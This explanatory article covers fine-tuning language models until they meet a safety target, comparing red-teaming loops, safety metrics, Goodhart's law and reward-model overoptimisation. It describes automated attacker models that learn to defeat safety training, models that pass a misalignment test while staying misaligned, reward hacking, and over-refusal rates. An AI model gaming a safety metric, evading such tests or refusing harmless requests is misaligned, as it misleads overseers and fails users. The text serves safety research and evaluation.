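# Fine-tuning a language model until it meets a safety target

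## What does it mean to fine-tune a model until it meets a safety target?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. They also use it to reduce harmful behaviour, such as helping with fraud or explaining how to build a weapon, and this is called safety fine-tuning. Nobody can yet determine how safe a model is by inspecting its internal numbers, so developers give it test prompts and count the bad answers to compute a safety metric. The target threshold is the value of that metric at which training stops or the model may be released. Fine-tuning a model until it meets a safety target means training it, measuring it, fixing what failed and measuring again until the metric reaches the threshold.

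### What a base model does with a harmful request

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Base models also repeat the question, invent extra questions or answer incoherently, according to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

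A base model continues a harmful request as it would any other text. The continuation depends on the training data, because patterns that are common there become common in the output (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Sometimes the likely continuation is the harmful answer, but surprisingly often it is a refusal. The research post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions on average, against 90% for the chat versions of the same models. These figures are rough because the test counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider spread, with Llama-3-8B refusing 48% of harmful queries, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the same three models complied 48%, 33% and 42% of the time, respectively.

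Researchers disagree about how much of this refusing comes from plain text prediction. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's training text, and that Qwen2's developers had mixed instruction data into theirs and had probably done the same for the earlier Qwen model in the test. Pythia 12B, whose training text is better documented, refused 13% of the time. Developers can also deliberately make a base model safer before fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a standard base model gave harmful answers to 44% of unsafe prompts, compared with 11% for one with safety material in its original training. None of these rates would satisfy a developer planning to release the model to the public.

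### Three ways to change the behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers word by word, just as it earlier learned to predict web text. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred examples of safe answers, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made a LLaMA model substantially safer. Training for helpfulness alone does not have this effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the official instruction-following version of Mistral-7B complied with roughly 70% of a set of clearly harmful requests.

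Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, so the model also gets examples of what to avoid. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on the pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to grade answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because without it the model can learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

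### Violation rate, attack success rate and over-refusal rate

Three fractions do most of the measuring. The violation rate is the share of test prompts on which the model's answer breaks the safety policy. The attack success rate is the violation rate on prompts that someone wrote to defeat the safety training. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Take an invented test with 150 prompts:

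| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers that break the policy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | 60 | 3 | 52 |
| Harmful request written to defeat safety training | 40 | 9 | 26 |
| Harmless request | 50 | 0 | 4 |

On the 100 harmful prompts, the violation rate is (3 + 9)/100, or 12%. The attack success rate is 9/40, or 22.5%, and the over-refusal rate is 4/50, or 8%. A developer who divided the same 12 violations by all 150 prompts would report a violation rate of 8%, so the rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Ten of the answers to harmful prompts are neither violations nor refusals, and might be safe warnings or gibberish.

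A model that refused everything would score 0% on the first two rates and 100% on over-refusal, so the over-refusal rate has to be reported with the other two. Bianchi and colleagues found that too much safety training made models refuse safe prompts that merely looked like unsafe ones, and Lambert recalls a 2023 chat model that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. But a low violation rate doesn't always come with more over-refusal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports both rates for 72 models; over-refusal averaged 11.9% and had almost no correlation with the violation rate (−0.099). This suggests that low violation rates aren't generally due to blanket refusal. Blanket refusal could still explain a particular model's low rate, so the developer has to check both numbers for that model.

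Someone also has to decide which answers break the policy. Often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, scores each answer on a scale, and the developer picks a cut-off. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful) and counts scores of 3 or higher as harmful. Raising the cut-off to 4 could lower the harmful rate even if the answers stayed the same.

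### The loop

With a metric in hand, the procedure fits in six steps.

1. Choose a safety metric, a target threshold for it and a limit on the over-refusal rate.
2. Fine-tune the model on the available safety data and save a copy, known as a checkpoint.
3. Put the test prompts to the checkpoint and compute the rates.
4. If the rates meet the target and the limit, stop.
5. If not, collect the prompts that drew bad answers and search for more like them. This deliberate search, by people or by models, is red teaming.
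6. Write good answers to those prompts, add them to the training data and return to step 2.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) automated nearly all of this at Meta, on a smaller scale than commercial training programmes. In each round, one model wrote attack prompts and the target model answered them. Two reward models graded the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target trained on the answers that scored high on both counts. Over four rounds, the target's violation rate on a fixed set of test prompts fell from 31.4% to 4.8%.

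The success rate of newly written attacks rose from 29.7% in the first round to 31.9% in the second, while the rate on the fixed test fell from 15.4% to 10.1%. By the fourth round, new attacks still succeeded 10.2% of the time, about twice the rate on the fixed test. Ge and colleagues stopped there, partly because they judged the model reasonably safe and partly because it now failed too rarely to provide enough material for another round.

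### Training on a metric and selecting with it

A developer can use a safety metric as the training signal. In reinforcement learning against a safety reward model, for example, each update pushes the model towards higher scores. The developer can also leave the metric out of training and use it only to choose which checkpoint to keep. Both uses optimise for the metric, so they favour models that score well, whether or not those models are safer.

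Passing a safety test may be weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model was trained to pass it than if the test was applied only after training. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models, one per idea, and tests them only at the end, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, and that every misaligned model has a similar model that is just as misaligned but passes. Training will probably find that similar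 model, so the chance of alignment stays near 10%. This last figure is the post's judgement, since nobody can be sure what path training would take.

The 50% figure assumes that each model is drawn independently, but developers use the last score to choose their next attempt, so they can gradually fit the test. The post acknowledges this but argues that it causes far fewer problems in practice than training on the test. The benefit is also smaller when the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the probability of alignment to about 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, disputes the clean division between signals used for training and signals used for testing. Ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment, so the practical question is which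 ones to train on and which to hold out.

The six-step loop lies somewhere between the two uses. The test score need not enter any update, but step 6 turns test failures into training data, so after several rounds the test has shaped the model considerably. Testing and training were more closely connected in *MART*, where the same safety reward model picked the training answers and graded the result. To guard against this risk, *MART* also used human graders. The violation rate fell from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the reward model and from 17.2% to 8.0% according to the human graders, so the improvement was real but smaller than the automatic score suggested. Some of the gap is probably ordinary grading error, because the reward model also undercounted violations by OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same prompts (2.7% against 5.6%), and Meta's reward model had no part in training GPT-4.

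### Training, development and held-out tests

The usual protection is to divide the prompts into three sets. Developers fine-tune the model on the training set, use a development test (also known as a validation set) to compare checkpoints and methods during the work, and leave a held-out test unused until the final estimate. If a developer changes the training in response to a disappointing held-out score, that test has become a development test, and the next estimate needs fresh prompts.

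Test prompts can also leak into training by accident. Lambert reports that Tülu 3's developers searched popular open training sets for eight-word sequences that matched test prompts, and found that WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, overlapped with safety evaluations. Outsiders cannot know which public tests a company trained on and which it kept out of training.

A clean held-out test catches overfitting but misses over-optimisation, two failures that Lambert distinguishes. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and worse on new prompts of the same kind. In over-optimisation, the model's score improves on new prompts too, but the metric stops matching what the developer wanted. For example, if the judge model wrongly passes a certain evasive style of answer, it will also pass that style on held-out prompts. Both failures can be called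 metric overfitting, meaning improvement on the safety metric that does not carry over to the behaviour it stands for.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a version that closely fits fine-tuning until a target is met. G is the true goal, M is the metric, and a state of the system is accepted only if M is at least some threshold c. In a safety target, M could be the measured share of safe answers and c could be 95%. The paper distinguishes four ways in which selection or intervention can break the link between M and G. The safety examples are hypothetical.

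- Regressional: M equals G plus noise, so choosing a high M also chooses lucky noise; the best of twenty checkpoints on a short test is probably a little worse than its score.
- Extremal: the link between M and G held for ordinary cases and fails at the extremes; a judge model that agreed with people about ordinary answers misgrades the odd ones that heavy training produces.
- Causal: the developer's own action moves M without moving G; training a model to open with an apology satisfies a test that looks for apologies, whatever follows.
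- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the metric; a contractor whose fee depends on a pass copies the test prompts into the training data.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. More careful design can reduce the error but not eliminate it.

### What "the model passed" can mean

Suppose the target is a violation rate of at most 5%, and the final checkpoint gives 4 bad answers to 100 held-out prompts. Saying the model passed may mean only that its measured score met the target, which is true given the judge and the cut-off.

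It may instead mean that the true violation rate, over all the prompts of this kind the developer could have drawn, is at most 5%. A result on a hundred prompts is weak evidence for that, since a model with a true rate of 7% would do as well or better about one time in six.

Or it may mean that the model behaves safely in use, with people who write in other languages, hold long conversations or connect the model to tools. Testing on more prompts of the same kind cannot establish this. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. But a judge model rated 96.2% of those refusals as low in quality, and the untuned model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Often it did not engage with the Hausa text at all. It wrote nothing harmful because it could hardly write Hausa, so its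 perfect score is no reason to expect that a later version with better Hausa would refuse harmful prompts.

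## How do developers run the rounds of training and testing?

Developers who follow the six-step loop still have to decide which model to start from, who writes the attack prompts, what to measure after each round and when to stop. Meta and Microsoft published their choices for models they released in 2023 and 2024. Several detailed accounts have since come from research groups that work with small open models and use one model to attack another.

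### Llama 2-Chat: people write the attacks

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) starts from a base model whose training text Meta chose not to filter for toxic material. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Meta wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. It warned against deploying the base model without significant safety tuning.

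That tuning had three stages. In the first, trained annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw unsafe answers, then wrote the answers the model should have given. Their instructions paired a topic, such as crime or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, so that the prompts were varied. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and then added any other information that was safe to give. Meta stopped collecting these demonstrations after a few thousand because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

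The second stage was reinforcement learning. Annotators wrote more attack prompts, compared several of the model's answers to each and picked the safest. Meta used these choices to train a safety reward model, separate from the one for helpfulness, and reused the prompts in the reinforcement learning.

In the third stage, context distillation, the developer puts an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a prompt. The model usually answers more safely with the instruction, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer without the instruction. Meta used the safety reward model to decide, for each prompt, whether to use the distilled answer. According to Ge and colleagues, the red-teaming effort involved more than 350 people, who produced 14 batches of prompts over several months.

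Meta also tested how much safety data to use. It trained six versions of the model, each on the same helpfulness data (about 900,000 examples) plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The two reward models then scored each version. Because every version had the same helpfulness data, a drop in helpfulness could not be due to having less of it.

Meta also compared two Llama 2-Chat checkpoints, one trained with attack prompts in the reinforcement learning stage and one without. The checkpoint trained with attack prompts had higher safety scores and fewer very low ones, while helpfulness scores held steady. Meta concluded that an extra safety stage does not notably harm helpfulness if there is enough helpfulness data, which for Llama 2-Chat was roughly ten times the amount of safety data.

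An average can stay steady even when the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Meta claimed a false refusal rate of 0.05%, but *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a LessWrong post about the release, called that figure clearly false. Meta may have measured mostly ordinary requests while the critics tried borderline ones, which could explain the disagreement.

For Llama 3, Meta set the share of safety data by balancing the violation rate against the over-refusal rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than 70-billion-parameter ones to reach comparable safety. The larger models were better at distinguishing attacks from borderline requests. Developers therefore can't assume that a mix tuned on one model will suit a smaller one.

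### MART: a model writes the attacks

Ge and colleagues wanted to replace most of the human prompt writers. They started from LLaMA-65B, a base model, and gave it light instruction tuning on about 3,850 examples of ordinary conversation, with harmful material removed. One copy of the tuned model became the attacker and another became the target. People wrote only a seed set of about 2,400 attack prompts. The researchers used roughly 1,700 of these for training and the rest for the fixed test.

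The attacker learned to write a new attack prompt on the same topic and in the same style as a given one. The target's training answers had to score above a threshold for both safety and helpfulness, which kept out bare refusals. For example, a refusal to write a tweet based on a stereotype scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was not used for training.

Ge and colleagues struggled to get enough good answers in the first and last rounds. In the first, few of the target model's answers passed both thresholds, so the team used context distillation to produce more. They dropped this method in later rounds because it no longer helped much and tended to make the improved model overcautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the ones that passed.

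The paper's headline result is an 84.7% reduction in violations after four rounds, as scored by the reward model; human graders found a reduction of 53.7%. The starting model had almost no safety training, which left a lot of room for improvement. The gain carried over to a public set of attack prompts from Anthropic, where the human-rated violation rate fell from 12.1% to 4.9%. Helpfulness fell by 3–4% between the first round and the fourth. Llama 2-Chat, which used hundreds of human red-teamers, was still safer, with a human-rated violation rate of 4.2% on the fixed test against 8.0% for the MART model.

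### Phi-3: a separate team does the breaking

The Phi-3 models are small enough that the smallest can run on a phone. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle with five stages, which Microsoft repeated several times:

1. Assemble safety data from public datasets, and write new examples aimed at weaknesses that the red team has reported.
2. Mix this with ordinary preference data and train the model, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimisation.
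3. Run safety and quality benchmarks on every checkpoint and pick release candidates.
4. Hand the candidates to the red team.
5. Use the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide what to fix next.

The red team worked independently of the trainers and did not have to look for the same kinds of harm that the training data covered. Its members posed as ordinary users who ask for harmful content directly and as more determined users who try to defeat the safety training. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and people checked the scores and corrected any errors.

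After all the rounds, over-refusal was still considerable. XSTest is a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble unsafe requests. The final models did as follows, with Meta's model for comparison:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
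| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Microsoft describes a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. In the last two rows, Meta's model refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium did but about a fifth as many of the safe ones, which suggests that the trade-off is not strict.

To measure the effect of the whole cycle, Microsoft tested the models before and after several rounds on prompts the red team had used. Harmful output fell by 75% on average. The report does not say whether Microsoft kept those prompts out of training. It may not have, since the first stage of the cycle turns the red team's findings into training data.

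If the prompts did go into training, the 75% shows that the repairs worked on the failures they targeted, but it would be weak evidence of how often a new attack succeeds. Keeping the exact prompts out of training would only partly solve the problem, because developers would still have used the set as a development test. Chance may also have improved the result. If the red team kept prompts because they had once drawn a harmful answer, some of those answers probably came up by chance, and any later model would look a little better on the same prompts.

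New prompts can succeed much more often than old ones. In *MART*'s last round, new attacks succeeded about twice as often as those in the fixed test. Microsoft's red team also found that a later release, Phi-3.5-MoE, still produced harmful content under some attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

### SEAS and MTSA: the attacker improves too

Since 2025, researchers have mostly kept MART's two competing models and changed how the models learn. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) started both models from the base model Llama-3-8B. They tuned the target on about 101,000 cleaned examples of general instruction following, and the attacker on 16,000 attack prompts they had gathered through crowdsourcing and from public datasets.

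In each of three rounds, Diao and colleagues built 5,000 seed prompts. The attacker wrote five new attacks from each seed and the target answered each attack five times, producing 125,000 answers. Llama Guard 2, a judge model from Meta, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. The target then trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same attack, and the attacker trained on pairs of successful and unsuccessful attacks from the same seed. MART's models had trained only on successes. Diao and colleagues mixed 2,000 safety pairs with 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each of the next two, to keep the model's general ability from falling.

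On a test drawn from the same collection as the seed prompts, the attack success rate fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, then 11.0%, then 7.0%. Diao and colleagues also ran every version of the attacker against every version of the target, with these attack success rates:

| Attacker | Target at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
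| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final target resists the original attacker almost completely, but the newest attacker succeeds against it 74% of the time, compared with 54.9% when the process began. Each target had trained only on attacks from the previous version of the attacker, and the attacker was improving at least as fast as the target. In *MART*, by contrast, new attacks became less successful over the last two rounds, perhaps because its attacker was weaker.

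A judge model that wrongly marks many answers as unsafe could also produce a high number like this. Such errors probably don't explain most of it, because Meta's chat version of Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to only 17.7% of the newest attacker's prompts. That model also wrongly refused many harmless prompts, so its low rate may partly reflect a tendency to refuse too often.

*SEAS* also tested whether the rounds are necessary. Microsoft had asserted that repeated rounds fix more than a single training run can. Diao and colleagues trained the starting model on the data from all three rounds in a single run. On their own test, attacks on this model succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the model trained in rounds. The single-run model also did worse on a benchmark of general conversation. At least in this experiment, the order of training mattered as well as the data. One likely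 reason is that later rounds train the model on mistakes it still makes, while a single run also trains it on mistakes that earlier rounds would have fixed.

These tests all used mostly or only single requests. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to conversations of up to five turns, where a user can work toward a harmful goal gradually. They started with two models already trained for chat, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-chat. In each of three rounds, they sampled 600 harmful goals for the attacker to pursue and 1,000 harmless prompts.

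In a conversation, an answer can look harmless and still lead towards a harmful one. Guo and colleagues therefore sampled two possible answers at a point in the conversation and let it run to its end from each. They scored the two endings and trained the target model to favour the answer that led to the better one. In the first round, when the target model was still easy to defeat, they also used a safety instruction to rewrite its harmful answers.

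Zephyr's failure rate against the final version of the attacker fell from 74.5% to 42.5%, 30.5% and then 23.5% over the three rounds. It also fell from 57.5% to 19.5% against a published multi-turn attack that was not used in training, which is better evidence that the model had learned something general. The effect on harmless requests is less clear, because the main results show the over-refusal score on XSTest improving from 0.283 to 0.231, while the paper's text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their safety benchmarks are static and cannot show how the model would perform when attackers change their methods.

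### Self-MOA: removing the old safety training first

Starting from a chat model makes it hard to know which safety behaviour the new method produced and which was already there. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) therefore first removed the safety training from four small chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then ran an automated procedure called Self-MOA for 15 rounds, and no person labelled the training answers.

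Each round produced about 1,000 attack prompts. One judge model scored the target model's answers for safety, and another scored them for helpfulness. Answers that differed enough in either score became preference pairs, and the target trained on them whenever about 1,000 pairs had accumulated. The number of training stages therefore varied by model, from five for Qwen2.5-1.5B to seven each for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B and eight for Gemma-2-2B. The training objective gave safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness 0.01.

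Safety on the attack datasets improved by an average of 41.2% over the stripped models. This doesn't show that the resulting models were safer than the versions Google, Meta and Alibaba had released. Saha and colleagues warn that the method may perform differently on a model that still has its safety training. Helpfulness fell by 9.4% on the same prompts, but part of that drop is desirable because a model that complies with a harmful request counts as helpful. On harmless prompts, helpfulness fell by 4.1%.

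A fairer comparison is with the same stripped models trained on PKU-RLHF, a fixed dataset of about 70,000 human-labeled examples. Self-MOA's models were 17.1% safer on the attack datasets and used between a sixth and an eleventh of the data. Saha and colleagues made this final measurement with a different judge model from the one that guided training, which avoids a weakness of *MART*. Even so, human graders found a smaller advantage of 7.9%.

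### Choosing which checkpoint goes forward

In the examples so far, the latest version of the model has gone on to the next round. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) explicitly chose which version to carry forward. They ran five cycles on four chat models, using over 18,000 medical prompts that ranged from harmless to severely harmful. In each cycle, the model answered the training prompts and a judge sorted the answers into acceptances, cautions and refusals. The researchers then trained one candidate on single answers marked good or bad, and added direct preference optimisation to produce a second.

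They compared the two candidates on 1,000 validation prompts, using one number:

0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − erroneous refusal rate)

The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for caution on moderately harmful requests. The erroneous refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused or answered with caution. The candidate with the higher number advanced to the next cycle. At the end, the best checkpoint went through a separate test of 2,000 prompts.

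A rule like this can select one of two candidates even when both are bad. One cycle of direct preference optimisation raised the safety score of Meditron-8B, a model with extra medical training, from 0.57 to 0.81, but it also raised the erroneous refusal rate from 17% to 79%. With these results, the formula gives about 0.67 for the original model and 0.57 for the new one, so the cycle made the model worse by the researchers' own measure. The rule compares the new candidates only with each other, so it would not by itself stop such a model from going forward. A developer could avoid this by including the previous checkpoint in the comparison.

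Nghiem and colleagues got better results when Llama-3B judged Meditron's answers than when Meditron judged its own, although Llama-3B also made errors about refusals. Meditron's judgments understated how strict it had become.

A held-out test can also consist of whole benchmarks. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI followed six safety benchmarks during the training runs, including HarmBench and XSTest, and saved four others for later evaluation. This is a useful precaution, but the two groups measure partly different things. The held-out benchmarks include one for social bias in question answering and one for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, while several of those followed during training concern harmful requests and attempts to defeat the model's safety training. A gap between the two groups' average scores could therefore come from overfitting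 or from the difference in subject.

### When the rounds stop

Six of these accounts describe repeated rounds in enough detail to compare how they ended:

| Account | Rounds | How the rounds ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 4 | Too few failures left to train on, and safety seemed reasonable |
| Microsoft | Several | Choice of the best release candidate |
| Diao and colleagues | 3 | No reason given |
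| Guo and colleagues | 3 | Number fixed in the settings |
| Saha and colleagues | 15 | Number fixed in the settings |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 5 | Number fixed, then choice of the best checkpoint |

None of the six publications gives a violation rate at which training would stop. This is understandable for a research paper, since an improvement over a baseline is enough to show that a method works. Microsoft, however, was preparing models for release, and it based its final choice on quality and safety evaluations. Its report doesn't mention a minimum score or a right for the red team to block a release.

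The drawback of stopping when failures run out is that a weak attacker runs out of successful prompts early, which makes the target look finished. Nghiem and colleagues suggest stopping when the gains stay below a small threshold for several cycles in a row, though they did not use this rule themselves. Their models improved mostly in the early cycles and then levelled off, so the rule would have saved computing time. They caution that scores fluctuate from one cycle to the next and that small gains can matter in medicine. The rule also doesn't check whether the model is safe, and a model can level off while it is still unsafe.

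A numerical target would address that last problem, but the developer would still have to say which test it applies to. Suppose Diao and colleagues had decided to stop once the attack success rate fell to 5%. Their model reached 3.8% on a public set of Anthropic's attack prompts after the first round, so training would have ended there if the target applied to that set. The same checkpoint still failed 21.4% of the time on their own test, and the model was still above 5% on that test after the third round.

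## Can the target be written into the training itself?

In the loop described so far, developers train a model, measure it and then decide whether the score is good enough. They can instead use constrained training, which makes the target a condition of the training, so that the model learns to be as helpful as possible while staying within a limit on harm. Its main advantage is that they don't have to guess in advance how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness.

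### Safe RLHF: a limit on the average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) applied this idea to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model. Crowdworkers ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also marked each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model classifies an answer as harmful if its cost is above zero and harmless if it is below zero.

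Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the problem is:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, R is the reward, C is the cost and d is the limit. E means the average over prompts and answers. The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

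L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the price of harm. Training changes the model to make L larger and changes λ to make L smaller. While the average cost is above d, the bracket is positive, so λ rises and harmful answers lose more points. Once the average cost is below d, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again. The update rule in *Safe RLHF* is:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + η × λ × (average cost − d)

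The step size η controls how fast λ moves. In the third round of training, Dai and colleagues used d = −3, η = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1. If the average cost is 2 at the first update, which is 5 above the limit, then ln(new λ) = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, so λ becomes 1.22.

To see the effect on the model, suppose it can answer a harmful request in two ways. A detailed harmful answer has reward 8 and cost 3, and a refusal has reward 2 and cost −2. Training favours whichever has the higher combined score, R − λC. The costs and rewards here are invented:

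| Stage | Average cost | Distance from limit | λ | Score of harmful answer | Score of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Update 1 | 2 | +5 | 1.22 | 4.34 | 4.44 |
| Update 2 | −1 | +2 | 1.35 | 3.96 | 4.69 |
| Update 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.21 | 4.37 | 4.42 |

At the start, training favours the harmful answer. After one update it slightly favours the refusal, and after the second it does so more strongly. By the third, the model is within the limit, so λ falls.

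After three rounds, with red teaming from the second round on, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Human raters also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed values of the multiplier, from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

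The developer still has to choose d. A limit of −3 is a value on the cost model's scale, not a violation rate, and it has no obvious meaning outside that model. Dai and colleagues also trained a new cost model in each round, so −3 may have meant slightly different things in the second and third rounds.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building a single ranking of answers into supervised training. The ranking puts safe, helpful answers first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones, harmful but unhelpful ones and finally detailed harmful ones. Mistral trained this way scored 95.2 for the safety of its generated answers,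 against 39.7 when trained with direct preference optimisation on a plain mixture of safety and helpfulness data. Its helpfulness was slightly lower, at 13.3 against 14.7. But this method has no d for setting a target, so a developer who has one would have to go back to checking it after training.

### Why a better score can mean a worse model

A stricter limit makes training optimise harder against the cost model, which only approximates human judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this kind of pressure on reward models. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its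 labels and optimised language models against these proxies.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score closely follows this curve:

gold score = x(a − b ln x)

Here x is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when x is about 2.7. It falls to 0.98 at x = 5 and returns to zero, the starting model's score, at x = 7.4. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see it improve throughout.

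The same thing happens without training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The curve has a slightly different form, x(a − bx). Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those for n up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the decline is regular and not an accident of a few training runs.

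Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the peak gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Ordinary noise in the proxy probably can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus simple random noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, though the gain would be smaller than it appeared. The fall suggests one of the other failures that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, such as a judge that misgrades the unusual answers heavy training produces.

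Gao and colleagues studied general instruction following, not safety, so their results do not show where a cost model would stop being reliable. The problem also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits direct preference optimisation and related methods. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality.

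More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) found that true performance grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. When the logarithm is smaller, allowing more divergence brings no benefit, and doubling the logarithm means going from, for example, 10,000 comparisons to 100 million.

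### Training up to the peak and no further

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) estimate the proxy score at which true quality peaks, called the proxy point. They use it as a constraint, training the model to reach that score but not exceed it. When there are several reward models, they give each its own multiplier, a weight that changes during training to keep every score in the range where it is still a useful guide to quality.

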